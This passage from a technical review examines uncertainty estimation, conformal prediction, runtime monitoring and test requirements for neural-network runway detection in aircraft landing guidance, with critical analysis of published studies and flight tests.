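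Such a simulator could show whether corners fail together in low sun, and for how long, which would be better than assuming that they fail independently. But the resulting failure rates would apply only to rendered images. Zhu and colleagues measure how well simulated scenes match real ones of the same category, such as coastal or desert airports, and say that this score is not a certified safety threshold. An image-comparison network can rate a rendered desert as similar to a real one even if the rendering lacks a reflection that would make a keypoint detector fail.

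## Learned uncertainty and conformal prediction: evidence from image datasets

The protection levels for keypoints start from a standard deviation that the network outputs for each corner. Researchers train and check these standard deviations on labelled runway images. They have also tried two methods that don't assume Gaussian errors: conformal prediction, which sets an error bound by counting errors on images kept out of training, and formal verification, which proves a bound under stated assumptions.

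### How a network learns the size of its errors

A label gives the true position of a corner, but nothing in the dataset gives the standard deviation of the network's error. The network has to learn it through the training loss. If it predicts a position $\mu$ with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true position is $y$, the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian is, apart from a constant,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma$$

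The first term penalises errors that are large compared with $\sigma$, and the second penalises a large $\sigma$. Suppose the root-mean-square error on one kind of image is 2 pixels. The average loss is then 2.0 if the network predicts a $\sigma$ of 1 pixel, 1.2 if it predicts 2 pixels and 1.5 if it predicts 4. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the root-mean-square error, so training pushes the predicted $\sigma$ towards that value.

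Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For a calibrated network, half the true positions fall below the predicted median, 90% fall below the predicted 90th percentile, and so on. Sharpness measures how narrow the predicted distributions are. A network that predicted nearly the same wide distribution for every image could be well calibrated over a whole dataset, but its protection levels would be needlessly large in clear weather.

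### A runway network with predicted uncertainty

The 2025 network of Valentin and colleagues adds a layer to a pretrained image-recognition network to produce one coarse heatmap per corner. With a standard ResNet18 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each heatmap has only 7 by 7 cells. Soft argmax converts the heatmap into probabilities and uses them to compute a weighted average of the cell positions, so the estimate can fall between cells. If one cell has a probability of 0.75 and its right-hand neighbour has 0.25, the estimate lies a quarter of the way from the first to the second.

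Another layer outputs a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation for each corner. It does not output correlations, so its outputs cannot indicate that glare has probably shifted two corner estimates together.

The researchers trained on 10,093 LARD images and validated on 1,261. They compared soft argmax with an ordinary output layer on three pre-trained networks, using the mean pixel error:

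| Pre-trained network | Ordinary output layer | Soft argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 px | 0.80 px |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 px | 0.65 px |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 px | 0.50 px |

All the models ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop. Their errors are measured in pixels of the cropped image. When a runway was too large for the crop, the researchers halved the image's resolution until it fitted, so an error of 0.8 pixels after two halvings is 3.2 pixels in the original.

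The validation images may also have been too easy. The paper describes a random split, so photographs of the same runway probably appear in both the training and validation sets. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divided LARD by runway instead, because images of one runway are so similar that a random split would leak information into the validation set.

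For the remaining tests, Valentin and colleagues used ResNet18. Its predicted standard deviation was typically about 1 pixel, and its calibration curve lay close to the ideal line, though slightly on the overconfident side. They suggest enlarging every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. (The loss printed in their paper counts the $\ln\sigma$ term twice. Minimising it as printed would make the standard deviations 29% too small, and correcting that would take an increase of 41%, so the formula may simply contain a misprint.)

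A 20% correction has a small effect near the centre of the distribution and a much larger one in the tails. Without it, a nominal 95% interval would contain about 90% of the errors. At 5.33 standard deviations, the exceedance rate would be about 9×10⁻⁶ instead of the nominal 10⁻⁷, or 90 times higher, even if the errors were perfectly Gaussian. Valentin and colleagues justify the Gaussian by the central limit theorem, since many small independent effects add up to a pixel error. This is a reasonable argument for ordinary errors, but it does not cover a corner placed on the wrong painted line, because that error has one large cause.

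### The fault test and its printed rule

The network's standard deviations also determine when the residual test raises an alert. Algorithm 1 in the paper computes the squared residual $s$, looks up the chi-square probability density at $s$, and rejects the image if the density is above a threshold $\tau$. For four corners and an unknown pose, there are two degrees of freedom and the density is

$$p(s) = \tfrac12 e^{-s/2}$$

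The density is largest when the keypoints fit the runway perfectly. With $\tau = 0.01$, the printed rule would therefore reject a good fit with $s = 0.5$, where the density is 0.39, and accept a very poor one with $s = 40$, where it is 10⁻⁹. The paper's text correctly describes the opposite rule, which raises an alert when the statistic exceeds a threshold set by the permitted false-alarm rate, such as 9.2 for a rate of 1%.

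Reversing the inequality would fix the algorithm only for four corners. With eight keypoints there are ten degrees of freedom, and the density is tiny near zero as well as at large values, so the reversed rule would reject nearly perfect fits. A correct implementation compares the probability of a value above $s$ with the permitted false-alarm rate.

Enlarging the standard deviations by 20% reduces false alarms, but a fault then has to be 20% larger to trigger an alert. One sentence in the paper says that slight underconfidence keeps the test more sensitive, which contradicts the paper's formula.

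On unaltered images, the residuals closely followed the theoretical chi-square distribution. The 184 m faults stood out clearly, but the researchers created them by moving the known runway points without changing the network's output. The predicted standard deviations therefore stayed as small as they were for correct predictions. If an image actually misled the network, the standard deviations might be larger, and the same geometric error would then stand out less.

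### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the Gaussian with a ranking of past errors. In the split version, a developer trains the network on one set of images and keeps another for calibration. The steps for a single corner are:

1. Run the finished network on $n$ calibration images and record a score for each, such as the pixel error.
2. Choose the permitted miss rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
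3. Take the score at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the radius $q$.
4. For a new image, draw a circle of radius $q$ around the predicted corner.

For example, suppose nine calibration images give errors of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.7 pixels. For a miss rate of 20%, $k$ is 8 and the radius is 2.0 pixels. For 10%, $k$ is 9 and the radius is 3.7 pixels. For 5%, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the method gives no finite radius.

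The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the samples carries no information. If the new image is exchangeable with the nine others, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The probability that it ranks among the eight smallest is therefore 80%. This holds for any error distribution and any network, although a bad network produces larger circles.

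Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, give the general result, in which the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the true position is inside}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

### Runway boxes that contain the whole runway

Usually, one network finds the runway and draws a box around it, and a second network locates the runway's corners within that box. If the box cuts off a corner, the second network never receives it. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, used conformal prediction to make these boxes large enough to contain the corners.

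Two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, were trained on 11,546 synthetic LARD images. For each side of the box, the score was the distance by which the true edge lay outside the predicted one, in pixels or as a fraction of the box's width or height. The allowed total miss rate of 30% was divided equally among the four sides, 7.5% each, so that the total holds even if the sides fail on different images. The enlarged boxes were tested on a fifth of a set of 2,315 real and synthetic images.

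The usual detection score, mean average precision (mAP), counts a box as correct if it overlaps the runway enough. Conformal mAP also requires the box to contain the whole runway. These are the results, with both scores out of 100:

| Detector and margin | Average margin per side | Boxes containing the runway | mAP | Conformal mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | – | – | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 8.8 px | 77.1% | 92.7 | 56.9 |
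| YOLOv5, proportional | 12.2 px | 75.9% | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, none | – | – | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 7.0 px | 75.7% | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 9.9 px | 73.9% | 96.7 | 52.7 |

Coverage exceeded the 70% target in every case, as expected from such a cautious division of the miss rate among the four sides. Scores without margins were near zero because even an accurate edge is about as likely to fall just inside the runway's edge as just outside it, so few boxes contain all four sides. When Zouzou and colleagues also counted boxes that contained most of the runway, averaging the scores over minimum fractions from 80% to 100%, the detectors without margins scored 47 and 52.

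Conformal mAP also understates coverage. A box that cuts off part of the runway counts as both a false detection and a missed runway, so with one runway per image the score is roughly the square of the coverage. For example, 77% coverage gives a score of about 59, close to the 56.9 in the table.

An average margin of 7 to 12 pixels is a small addition for a crop that usually contains the runway. But a miss rate of 30% is 1.5 million times the integrity risk for Category I. The coverage figure also applies only to boxes that the detector drew, so it excludes runways that the detector failed to find.

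### From keypoint regions to a set of poses

A landing system needs a bound on position, and Yang and Pavone show how to get one from keypoint regions without linearising the camera equations. Their score for an image is the worst score among its keypoints, so one calibration covers all the keypoints jointly, however their errors are correlated. This avoids the independence assumption that is a major problem for the protection levels of Bruvik and colleagues.

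In the simplest version, a keypoint's score is its pixel error multiplied by the highest probability in its heatmap. Its region is a circle whose radius is the calibrated limit divided by that probability, so halving the probability doubles the radius. The pose set contains every pose that would place all the known points inside their regions. The true pose belongs to this set exactly when every true keypoint is inside its region, so the pose set has the same coverage as the keypoint regions have jointly.

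The last step finds the pose in the set furthest from the estimate. This is a hard optimisation problem, but a relaxed version gives a safe upper limit on the distance. Solving the relaxed version took about 8 seconds per image on a workstation, which is much too slow for a landing approach.

Yang and Pavone tested the method on 1,214 images of eight small objects on a table. They calibrated it on 200 of these images for miss rates of 10% and 40%, and coverage was generally within five percentage points of the target. The 200 images stayed in the test set, so the check was slightly less independent than it should have been. Some of the bounds were useless because they allowed a rotation error of 180 degrees.

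The distance bound for a runway would be just as loose. At 5 km, regions with a radius of only 5 pixels around the corners would be consistent with distances that differ by hundreds of metres.

### Bounds proved from a model of the image

Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee than a probability, because its bound holds for every image that meets its assumptions. The risk then depends on how often real images violate those assumptions.

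In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) wrote the geometry of a camera and a runway as a neural network with hand-chosen weights. They divided the possible aircraft positions into small regions and calculated the set of all runway images that each region could produce. A filter compares the camera image with these sets and picks the matching region. An ordinary trained network then estimates the position, and the system replaces any estimate that falls outside the region.

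The proof of the error bound assumes that nothing else in the image looks like a runway, and that no other object or noise affects the pixels close to the runway's edges. The bound therefore doesn't cover some of the hazards that matter most for landing, including parallel runways, glare, and vehicles on the runway edge.

The filter was tested with an event camera, which records changes in brightness, on a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. Building the filter for 27 regions took about nine hours, although the regions covered only 20 cm of height, 20 cm of distance and a narrow range of pitch angles. The camera recorded 1,320 images, and the position errors were within the bound in the two examples described.

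*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also calculates a certified set of poses from 200 by 200 pixel images of a simulated landing. The set contained the true pose in all 100 random cases. This result helps check for programming mistakes, but the guarantee comes from the proof and holds only for images that match the proof's model. The sets were larger at long range, where different poses produce nearly identical images.

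In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), Luo, Wei and colleagues verified a network trained on real photographs of parked airliners seen from above. They took a photograph and a few altered copies, for example with a vehicle added, and considered every blend of them. A verification program then tried to prove that each of 23 keypoints stayed within its own error limit for all the blends. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) instead verifies all the keypoints of an image together.

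This kind of proof covers only images that differ slightly from one photograph. Luo and colleagues examined brightness changes of one or two levels on a scale of 0 to 255, far less than a passing cloud would cause. They also use a linear approximation to convert keypoint limits into pose error, and they estimate how often it holds only by sampling. A verified network could therefore still fail on a different photograph, even one of the same runway taken an hour later.

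### How many calibration samples an integrity bound needs

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the tail of the error distribution, so it has to observe the tail. The position $k$ must not exceed $n$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

Conformal prediction needs about 5 million exchangeable samples for the Category I integrity risk of 2×10⁻⁷, and about a billion for 10⁻⁹. Splitting the risk over the four sides of a box, as Zouzou and colleagues do, raises the Category I requirement to 20 million. The whole LARD dataset, as they divided it, contains fewer than 17,000 images.

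Even 5 million samples guarantee the miss rate only on average over possible calibration sets. With that many samples, the bound is the largest error in the calibration set, and some sets happen to contain no very large error. The chance that the true miss rate is above 2×10⁻⁷ would be about 37%. The developer would need about 15 million samples to reduce that chance to 5%.

Yang and Pavone warn that exchangeability typically fails for a single video sequence, so video isn't an easy way to collect calibration data. Their dataset satisfied exchangeability because the photographers divided the space of viewpoints evenly and took at most one picture from each part. A developer could sample approaches similarly, but the samples would also have to reflect how often aircraft use each runway and encounter each kind of weather.

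The problem is worse if the system has to work at runways outside the calibration set. Each runway then naturally counts as one sample, with its worst error as the score. Dario and colleagues tested on 79 runways, more than most developers have. With 79 samples, a finite bound exists only for miss rates of 1 in 80 or higher. A miss rate of 2×10⁻⁷ would require about five million runways, more than exist in the world.

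Even with enough samples, a conformal bound could be too large to use. If the network detects a parallel runway 300 m away instead of the correct one in one approach in a million, a bound at 2×10⁻⁷ must include that error, which is about 440 pixels at 5 km. The inflated Gaussian has the same weakness.

### Calibration by condition

The guarantee is an average over all the conditions in the calibration set. Suppose pixel errors have a standard deviation of 1 pixel in clear weather and 3 pixels in haze, and each condition makes up half of the images. A limit of 4.9 pixels contains 95% of all errors, but nearly all of those in clear weather and only 90% of those in haze.

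At the low failure probabilities that integrity requirements allow, an average can hide much larger differences between conditions, as it can for fault rates. If low sun on a wet runway occurred in one approach in 10,000, a bound that failed in one of every 500 of those approaches, and never in any others, would still meet an overall limit of 2×10⁻⁷.

Group-conditional methods address this by calibrating separately for each runway or kind of weather. In the example, the limit would be 5.9 pixels in haze and 2.0 pixels in clear weather. This is better than a single limit, but each group needs its own $1/\alpha$ samples. Calibrating 50 groups would therefore take 250 million samples instead of 5 million, most of them from rare conditions.

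Shift-aware methods adjust for a known difference between the calibration images and the images in service. If haze is ten times as common at one airport as in the calibration set, the developer can give hazy images ten times the weight. But the developer has to know that ratio, and heavy weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set. Weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the calibration set.

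Zouzou and colleagues mention another variant that uses networks whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input. A developer can then widen the bound to cover any image change up to a chosen size. This would work for sensor noise, but probably not for a repainted threshold, which changes many pixels at once.

### Adding runtime monitors

Another approach is to accept a bound with a moderate miss rate and use a monitor to reject the images on which the bound would fail. Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on runway detection. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the normal approach region. The second measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if these values are extreme compared with those of the training images. The third examines the detector's internal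 features and rejects images that produce patterns that did not occur with correct detections.

They trained a small YOLOv5 detector on 6,410 synthetic images from 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 from 79 others. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew a false box or placed the box too inaccurately. The last column follows from the published figures:

| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong among accepted images |
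|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2% | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since all three together remove about half of the dangerous images. However, the three monitors reject 41% of all images, and the network is nearly as likely to be wrong on the remaining images as on the full set. On this test set, the monitor of image statistics did hardly better than random rejection. The monitor of internal features was the most selective, with 38% of its rejections justified.

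The image statistics worked much better on images that the researchers had deliberately degraded. Under heavy fog, using the statistics as a monitor reduced the share of images that were wrong but accepted from 29.3% to 1.2%, but only by rejecting about 95% of all images. Under medium frosted blur, the monitor missed most of the errors, and the share fell only from 38.6% to 32.7%.

These results are a weak test of what monitoring could achieve, because the detector was small and the monitors were deliberately simple. Dario and colleagues say that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use. The monitor of operating conditions also needs an independent source of position. They suggest a GPS-like sensor, which interference could disable.

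A landing system could still combine conformal prediction with monitoring, much as satellite navigation combines error bounds with consistency checks. A developer could calibrate a bound that the error exceeds in one of 1,000 approaches, which needs about 1,000 exchangeable approaches. For a combined risk of 2×10⁻⁷ per approach, the monitor could then miss only one in 5,000 of the cases in which the error exceeds the bound. Measuring that rate directly would take about 5,000 such cases, and therefore 5 million approaches, as many as calibrating the bound alone to 2×10⁻⁷. Adding a monitor thus reduces the data needed only if its miss rate comes from analysis instead of counting. Camera geometry allows such an analysis when a single runway corner is misplaced, but not when the network mistakes one runway for another.

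## Detection scores and flight-test errors compared with navigation requirements

Tests of runway detectors usually measure how closely a network's boxes and keypoints match the labels in test images. A high score does not establish navigation accuracy or integrity, because the same score can correspond to different position errors in metres. The scores are also calculated over individual images, whereas the navigation requirements apply to whole approaches.

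### The scores and the navigation measures they resemble

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a detector's box matches the labelled box around the runway. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

A detection counts as correct if its IoU is above a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled runways that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over all object classes, here only runways. mAP50 and mAP75 use IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, while plain mAP usually averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

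Mean keypoint error is the average distance in pixels between predicted and labelled keypoints.

| Score | Navigation measure it resembles | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | Accuracy | The same value can mean 3 m of position error or 100 m |
| Precision | Integrity | Counts all false boxes, including those a monitor would reject |
| Recall | Availability or continuity | Counts single missed images, which a tracker can bridge |
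| mAP | Integrity and availability together | Covers many confidence thresholds, while an aircraft uses one |
| Mean keypoint error | 95% accuracy | Rare large errors hardly change it |

A high IoU doesn't guarantee that the box contains the whole runway. A box that is 10% too narrow and one that is 11% too wide both have an IoU of about 0.9, but only the narrow one cuts off part of the runway. The conformal mAP of Zouzou and colleagues counts the narrow box as wrong.

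### An IoU of 0.9 in metres

Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size, with width $w$, but shifts it sideways by $d$. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

An IoU of 0.9 corresponds to a sideways shift of the box by 5.3% of its width. If the aircraft is lined up with the runway, the box is as wide as the runway's near end, so on a 50 m wide runway the shift is equivalent to a lateral error of 2.6 m at any distance.

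A box of the wrong width causes a larger position error, because the distance is computed from the runway's apparent width. A 5% width error shifts the position by about 50 m along-track at 1 km, or 250 m at 5 km. Yet this box has an IoU of 0.95, which is higher than the shifted box's.

| IoU | Lateral error if the box is shifted | Along-track error at 1 km if the box is too wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.3 m | 50 m |
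| 0.9 | 2.6 m | 100 m |
| 0.75 | 7.1 m | 250 m |
| 0.5 | 16.7 m | 500 m |

These errors do not pass directly into the position when a second network locates the corners inside the box, so a detector's mAP is very weak evidence of the final position's accuracy.

### The LARD datasets

*LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset behind many of the results in earlier sections. Its 14,433 training images show 32 runways at 16 airports, all rendered with Google Earth Studio, a tool that turns satellite imagery into views from a chosen camera position. The test set has 2,221 rendered images of 79 runways and 103 frames from videos of real landings. (The stated total of 2,315 is nine lower than the sum.) Real footage makes up about 0.6% of the dataset. The main task assumes clear daylight and a fully visible runway.

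The rendered test images show airports that are absent from the training set, so they can test whether a network recognises new runways. There are only 103 real frames, so even if they were independent and a network got them all right, its failure rate could still be almost 3% at 95% confidence. These frames also come from online videos with a known time to landing but no record of the camera or the aircraft's position, so a developer can measure pixel errors on them but not position errors.

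*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expanded the LARD dataset to about 110,000 images of 260 airports, half of them reserved for testing. The images came from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Performance could drop similarly on images from real cameras.

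Runway corners in public databases are often wrong by several metres, and each source places the runways slightly differently. To correct this, the researchers rendered each threshold from above, trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled images to find the markings, and calculated the corner coordinates from its output. This gives each source consistent labels but also removes the survey errors that a real landing system would face.

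One detector scored 0.97 for mAP50, 0.81 for mAP75 and 0.70 for mAP on the same test images. The scores fall as the required overlap (IoU) increases, partly because a 50 m runway at 5 km is only about 9 pixels wide in these images, so an IoU of 0.9 allows a shift of only half a pixel. None of these scores is a failure rate. The detector drew 80,002 boxes for 53,610 runways, so at least 26,000 were surplus. Most of the surplus boxes probably had low confidence, which would explain why they hardly affected mAP50.

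The benchmark also doesn't test whether a system picks the right runway, although picking the wrong one is one of the most dangerous failures. It labels every runway whose approach region contains the aircraft, and that region extends 3 degrees to either side of the centreline. An extended score (e-mAP) also doesn't penalise detections of runways when the aircraft is up to 6 degrees off their centrelines. Suppose an aircraft is lined up with the left-hand of two parallel runways, 300 m apart with aligned thresholds. A box around the right-hand runway counts as correct when the aircraft is more than 5.7 km away, and it doesn't lower the extended score until the aircraft is within 2.9 km. This scoring is reasonable for a detector that has no information about the destination.

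Each image in LARD 2.0 shows a single random position, so the dataset can't be used to measure how long an error lasts. In *Vision-Based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues (2025) used the original LARD generator to make videos of whole approaches and tested runway tracking and pose estimation on them. Similar videos could be used to measure how long errors last, though only in rendered scenes.

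### Errors that averages hide

Suppose a test covers 100 approaches with 1,500 images each, and the keypoint error is 1 pixel in every image except during ten seconds of one approach. In the 100 images from those ten seconds, the network places both near corners 100 pixels too low. The mean error over the whole test rises only from 1.00 to 1.07 pixels, and the 95th percentile stays at 1 pixel. But as the aircraft flies from 1.7 km to 1 km from the threshold, the error in its computed height falls from 23 m to 14 m. The error exceeds the 10 m alert limit for all ten seconds, longer than the six-second time-to-alert. Without an alert, one approach in 100 has produced hazardously misleading information, 50,000 times the rate that Category I permits.

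Scattered over all the approaches, the same 100 bad images would give the same mean but do far less harm.

Recall has the same weakness. The Swiss company Daedalean and the FAA studied a landing system for small aircraft. Their report, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), calculates how often the system's tracker would lose the runway if the detector missed it in 10% of images. At six images per second over five minutes, the probability is 1.6% if the tracker stops tracking after five misses in a row and 1.6×10⁻⁷ if it stops after ten. The calculation assumes for simplicity that misses are independent, but glare that hides the runway for two seconds causes 12 misses in a row. If that happened on one approach in 1,000, the tracker would lose the runway at least that often under either limit, which is about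 12 times the continuity risk that Category I permits per approach.

The same study reports both median and 95th-percentile errors for its keypoint network. The network does not locate corners but estimates six features of the runway's shape in the image. One of them is the distance from the threshold to the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if extended. These are the errors in that distance at one stage of training:

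| Images | Median error | 95th percentile | Errors within one predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 1.6 px | 18.3 px | 76% |
| Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 px | 31.9 px | 80% |
| Valkaria, Florida | 1.8 px | 12.9 px | 63% |
| Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 px | 51.6 px | 28% |
| Runways excluded from training | 17.3 px | 312.5 px | 27% |

If the errors were Gaussian and centred on zero, 68% would fall within one standard deviation and the 95th percentile would be 2.9 times the median. Here the 95th percentile is between 7 and 29 times the median. Mixing images from different distances probably explains part of this difference, but not why the network was so overconfident on unfamiliar runways.

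Averaged over the training approaches, errors also had to be about three seconds apart to be effectively independent. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate a performance guarantee that assumes a million independent test images, which they equate to 46 hours of flight at six images per second. At one independent sample every three seconds, those 46 hours would contain only about 55,000. They also left one runway out of the calculation because its errors were clearly biased. That may be acceptable in an illustration, but that runway would matter most in a safety case.

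### The Stanford diagram

The Stanford diagram, which plots protection level against actual error for each position estimate, is a better format for reporting such tests. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal, and lines at the alert limit divide the diagram into regions:

| Protection level (PL) | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below the alert limit | Below the PL | Normal operation |
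| Above the alert limit | Below the PL | System unavailable, bound correct |
| Below the alert limit | Above the PL, below the alert limit | Misleading information |
| Below the alert limit | Above the alert limit | Hazardously misleading information |
| Above the alert limit | Above the PL | Bound wrong, but the system is already unavailable |

Drawing the diagram requires a dataset that contains the aircraft's true position, the computed position, and the protection level that the system calculated without access to the true position. The true position must come from a reference that is independent of the camera and has errors much smaller than the alert limit. The dataset should also record times and alerts, since an error that triggers an alert within six seconds doesn't count as an integrity failure in Category I. Recording the runway, light and weather allows a separate diagram for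 each condition.

LARD's rendered images come with the true camera position. A developer could add a pose solver and the protection level formula of Bruvik and colleagues, and plot error against protection level with one point per image. Plotting every frame of a video would count 100 uneventful approaches as 150,000 independent successes, so for video it would be better to plot one point per approach, at the moment when the error is largest relative to the protection level.

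### Flight tests by Daedalean and the FAA

Daedalean demonstrated its system to the FAA in Florida on 31 March 2021, on two flights of a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. The report's summary gives the number of approaches as 18, but its appendix plots 20. Only some of the runways had appeared in the training data. The study evaluates guidance from about 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold. The system is intended for use in daylight with at least 4 km of visibility.

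On the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the time. If this means 0.3 degrees to either side, the vertical guidance could be off by 24 m at the start and 8 m at the end. An ILS glide path monitor in Category I has to act when a 3-degree path shifts by 0.225 degrees. Balduzzi and colleagues had no better reference than GPS, and they assigned it an uncertainty of 10 m. That is as large as the vertical alert limit, so these flights could not have shown whether the system met that limit.

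The failures tell more than the average performance:

- When a parallel runway came into view first, the system failed to lock on to the intended one. Its estimated uncertainty was high, and it gave no guidance.
- During cruise, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.
- A wrong runway width in the database led to wrong distances and heights, although the approach angles remained correct.
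- On the evening flight, the system locked on to something outside the runway on the sixth approach and gave erroneous guidance. A similar failure occurred on the eighth.
- At the final landing in low light, it did not detect a runway that the FAA pilots could see.

The summary's statement that the system "performed well and failure cases were well understood" is fair for a prototype demonstration, but erroneous guidance on two of 20 approaches would be a very poor integrity result. The detector for out-of-distribution images (those unlike the training data) was switched off because it was unfinished. If the later version easily detects the situation on the sixth approach and withholds guidance, as the report says, the integrity failure would become a loss of continuity.

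That detector runs four networks on each image and rejects the image if their combined uncertainty is too large. At the chosen threshold, the report gives a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 98.6%. Recall rises as the threshold becomes more lenient, so these figures must refer to accepting runway images. If so, the detector rejects 3.6% of runway images, and 1.4% of the images it accepts contain no runway. The researchers chose the threshold using the same data, so performance on new images may be worse. The detector would probably also accept an image of a parallel runway, since it looks like any other runway.

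In a later report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine how to connect a network's test results to hazards for the aircraft. Their example is a hypothetical system that aligns an aircraft with the centreline after touchdown. They argue that analysing a network in isolation is not enough for safety-critical use.

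### Accuracy from a small number of approaches

A modest flight programme with a precise position reference could provide good evidence of 95% accuracy. Flight data from Yu and colleagues suggest that the 4 m vertical figure for Category I is achievable in favourable conditions. If the height error at the decision height is below 4 m on all of 20 independent approaches, this shows with 95% confidence that the error stays below 4 m on at least 86% of such approaches. Showing the same for 95% of approaches takes 59 independent approaches, all with errors below 4 m.

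The result would apply only to the mix of runways, light and weather in the test. Even within that mix, 59 approaches without an integrity failure would rule out only failure rates above about 5%, which is 250,000 times the Category I integrity risk.

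## How many approaches a test would need

Fifty-nine good approaches are enough to support a 95% accuracy figure. The same reasoning gives the length of a test for integrity. If an integrity failure has probability $p$ per approach, $n$ independent approaches all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below $p$, a developer needs a run of successes that a worse system would produce at most 5% of the time:

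$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If one approach fails, the factor of 3 rises to about 4.7. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly five approaches a day:

| Risk to be shown, per approach | Approaches, no failures | Approaches, one failure | Fleet time, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 6 days |
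| 2×10⁻⁷ (Category I) | 15 million | 24 million | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (Category III) | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1,600 years |

Airlines worldwide make tens of millions of flights a year, so the Category III test would take decades even if every flight took part. The first row gives the rate at which Thys and colleagues assume vision faults occur, about once in 10,000 approaches. A large test programme could check that rate, but not how often the monitor would miss such faults.

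A system that only just meets the requirement would probably fail the test. If its true risk is 10⁻⁷, half the Category I limit, it will average 1.5 failures in 15 million approaches and have a 22% chance of having none. For a 95% chance of passing, its true risk would have to be about 1/58 of the limit.

The test also needs an independent record of the aircraft's position on every approach, since an integrity failure raises no alert.

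### Butler and Finelli on testing software

Butler and Finelli argued against such tests for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight corresponds to one failure in about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would appear after 114 years on average.

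Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten the test enough. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli also consider running three separately written versions and taking a vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second, the probability that two versions fail together is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if failures are independent, but could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 if they aren't. Testing can't show whether failures are independent, because joint failures are too rare for the test to observe. If they occurred once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show none, and a developer might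 wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

Experiments with less reliable programs give good reason to doubt that failures are independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Multiplying the failure rates of a network and a monitor that share a camera also assumes independence, so it is open to the same doubt.

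### What prior belief can add

Nobody judges a system on test results alone. Engineers also know how it was designed and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use Bayesian statistics to work out how much this knowledge can contribute. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

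$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the assessor's belief before the test. With no useful prior knowledge, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure then has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000.

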